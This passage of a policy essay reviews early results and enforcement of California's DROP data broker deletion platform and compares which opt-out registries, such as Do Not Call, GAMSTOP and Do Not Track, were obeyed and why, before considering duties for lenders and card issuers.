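More than 242,000 people signed up in the first eight weeks, beating the agency's forecasts, according to PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* (2026). Sign-ups then slowed, and the total reached 300,000 in early June, but it had passed 500,000 by 25 August (MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026)). Sign-ups picked up again around the date when brokers had to start deleting data, which probably brought publicity and gave people a better reason to join. Still, only a little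 over 1% of Californians have signed up.

A broker can owe $200 a day for failing to register, and $200 a day for each valid request it fails to carry out. Ignoring 10,000 requests would cost it $2 million a day. A Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. That amount equals 182 days of fines at $200 a day.

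Some data brokers have registered with false details. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that even an honest mistake can cost a broker $200 for every day it stays in the public register. A broker that never registers is harder to catch, because the agency first has to discover it exists.

It is too early to say how much data the brokers have deleted. CalPrivacy plans to review their results from the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026), but the agency doesn't appear to have published any figures as of early December. It will also need a way to audit brokers' records, since people can't check whether a company they have never dealt with has deleted their file.

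### What the lists that held had in common

The lists differ in whether the law required anyone to obey, whether the authorities could find those who didn't, how much a check cost and whether penalties reached the offenders:

| List and who had to obey | Legal duty | Easy to find | Cheap check | Penalties reach them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Call: ordinary telemarketers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Far fewer calls in the early years |
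| Do Not Call: illegal robocallers | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely | Billions of calls continue |
| GAMSTOP and Spelpaus: licensed sites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly obeyed |
| GAMSTOP and Spelpaus: unlicensed sites abroad | Hard to enforce | Often not | They don't use it | Rarely | Excluded players can still gamble |
| Do Not Track: websites | No | Yes | Yes | No penalties | Widely ignored |
| Global Privacy Control: websites | In some states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly obeyed |
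| DROP: registered data brokers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too early to tell |

The lists worked best when a company could be identified and found, and had something to lose, such as a licence or access to the phone network. Making a list easy to check did little by itself. Websites could easily read Do Not Track signals, but ignored them because they were free to. A legal duty wasn't enough either, since robocallers ignored theirs.

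Most lenders fit that description, and so do large electricity suppliers and the companies behind well-known agents. A registry could reasonably put duties on all of them. It is harder to put duties on small shops, because a check that costs a bank almost nothing could be a burden for someone selling candles online.

Foreign shops are the closest match to the unlicensed casinos. An American regulator may never collect a fine from a seller abroad, but the seller still needs a card network and a bank to get paid. If Denise's card issuer must decline the payments she has refused, the seller loses the sale even if it never checks the registry. The issuer would still need to know that an agent was paying, unless she had blocked all payments to foreign sellers.
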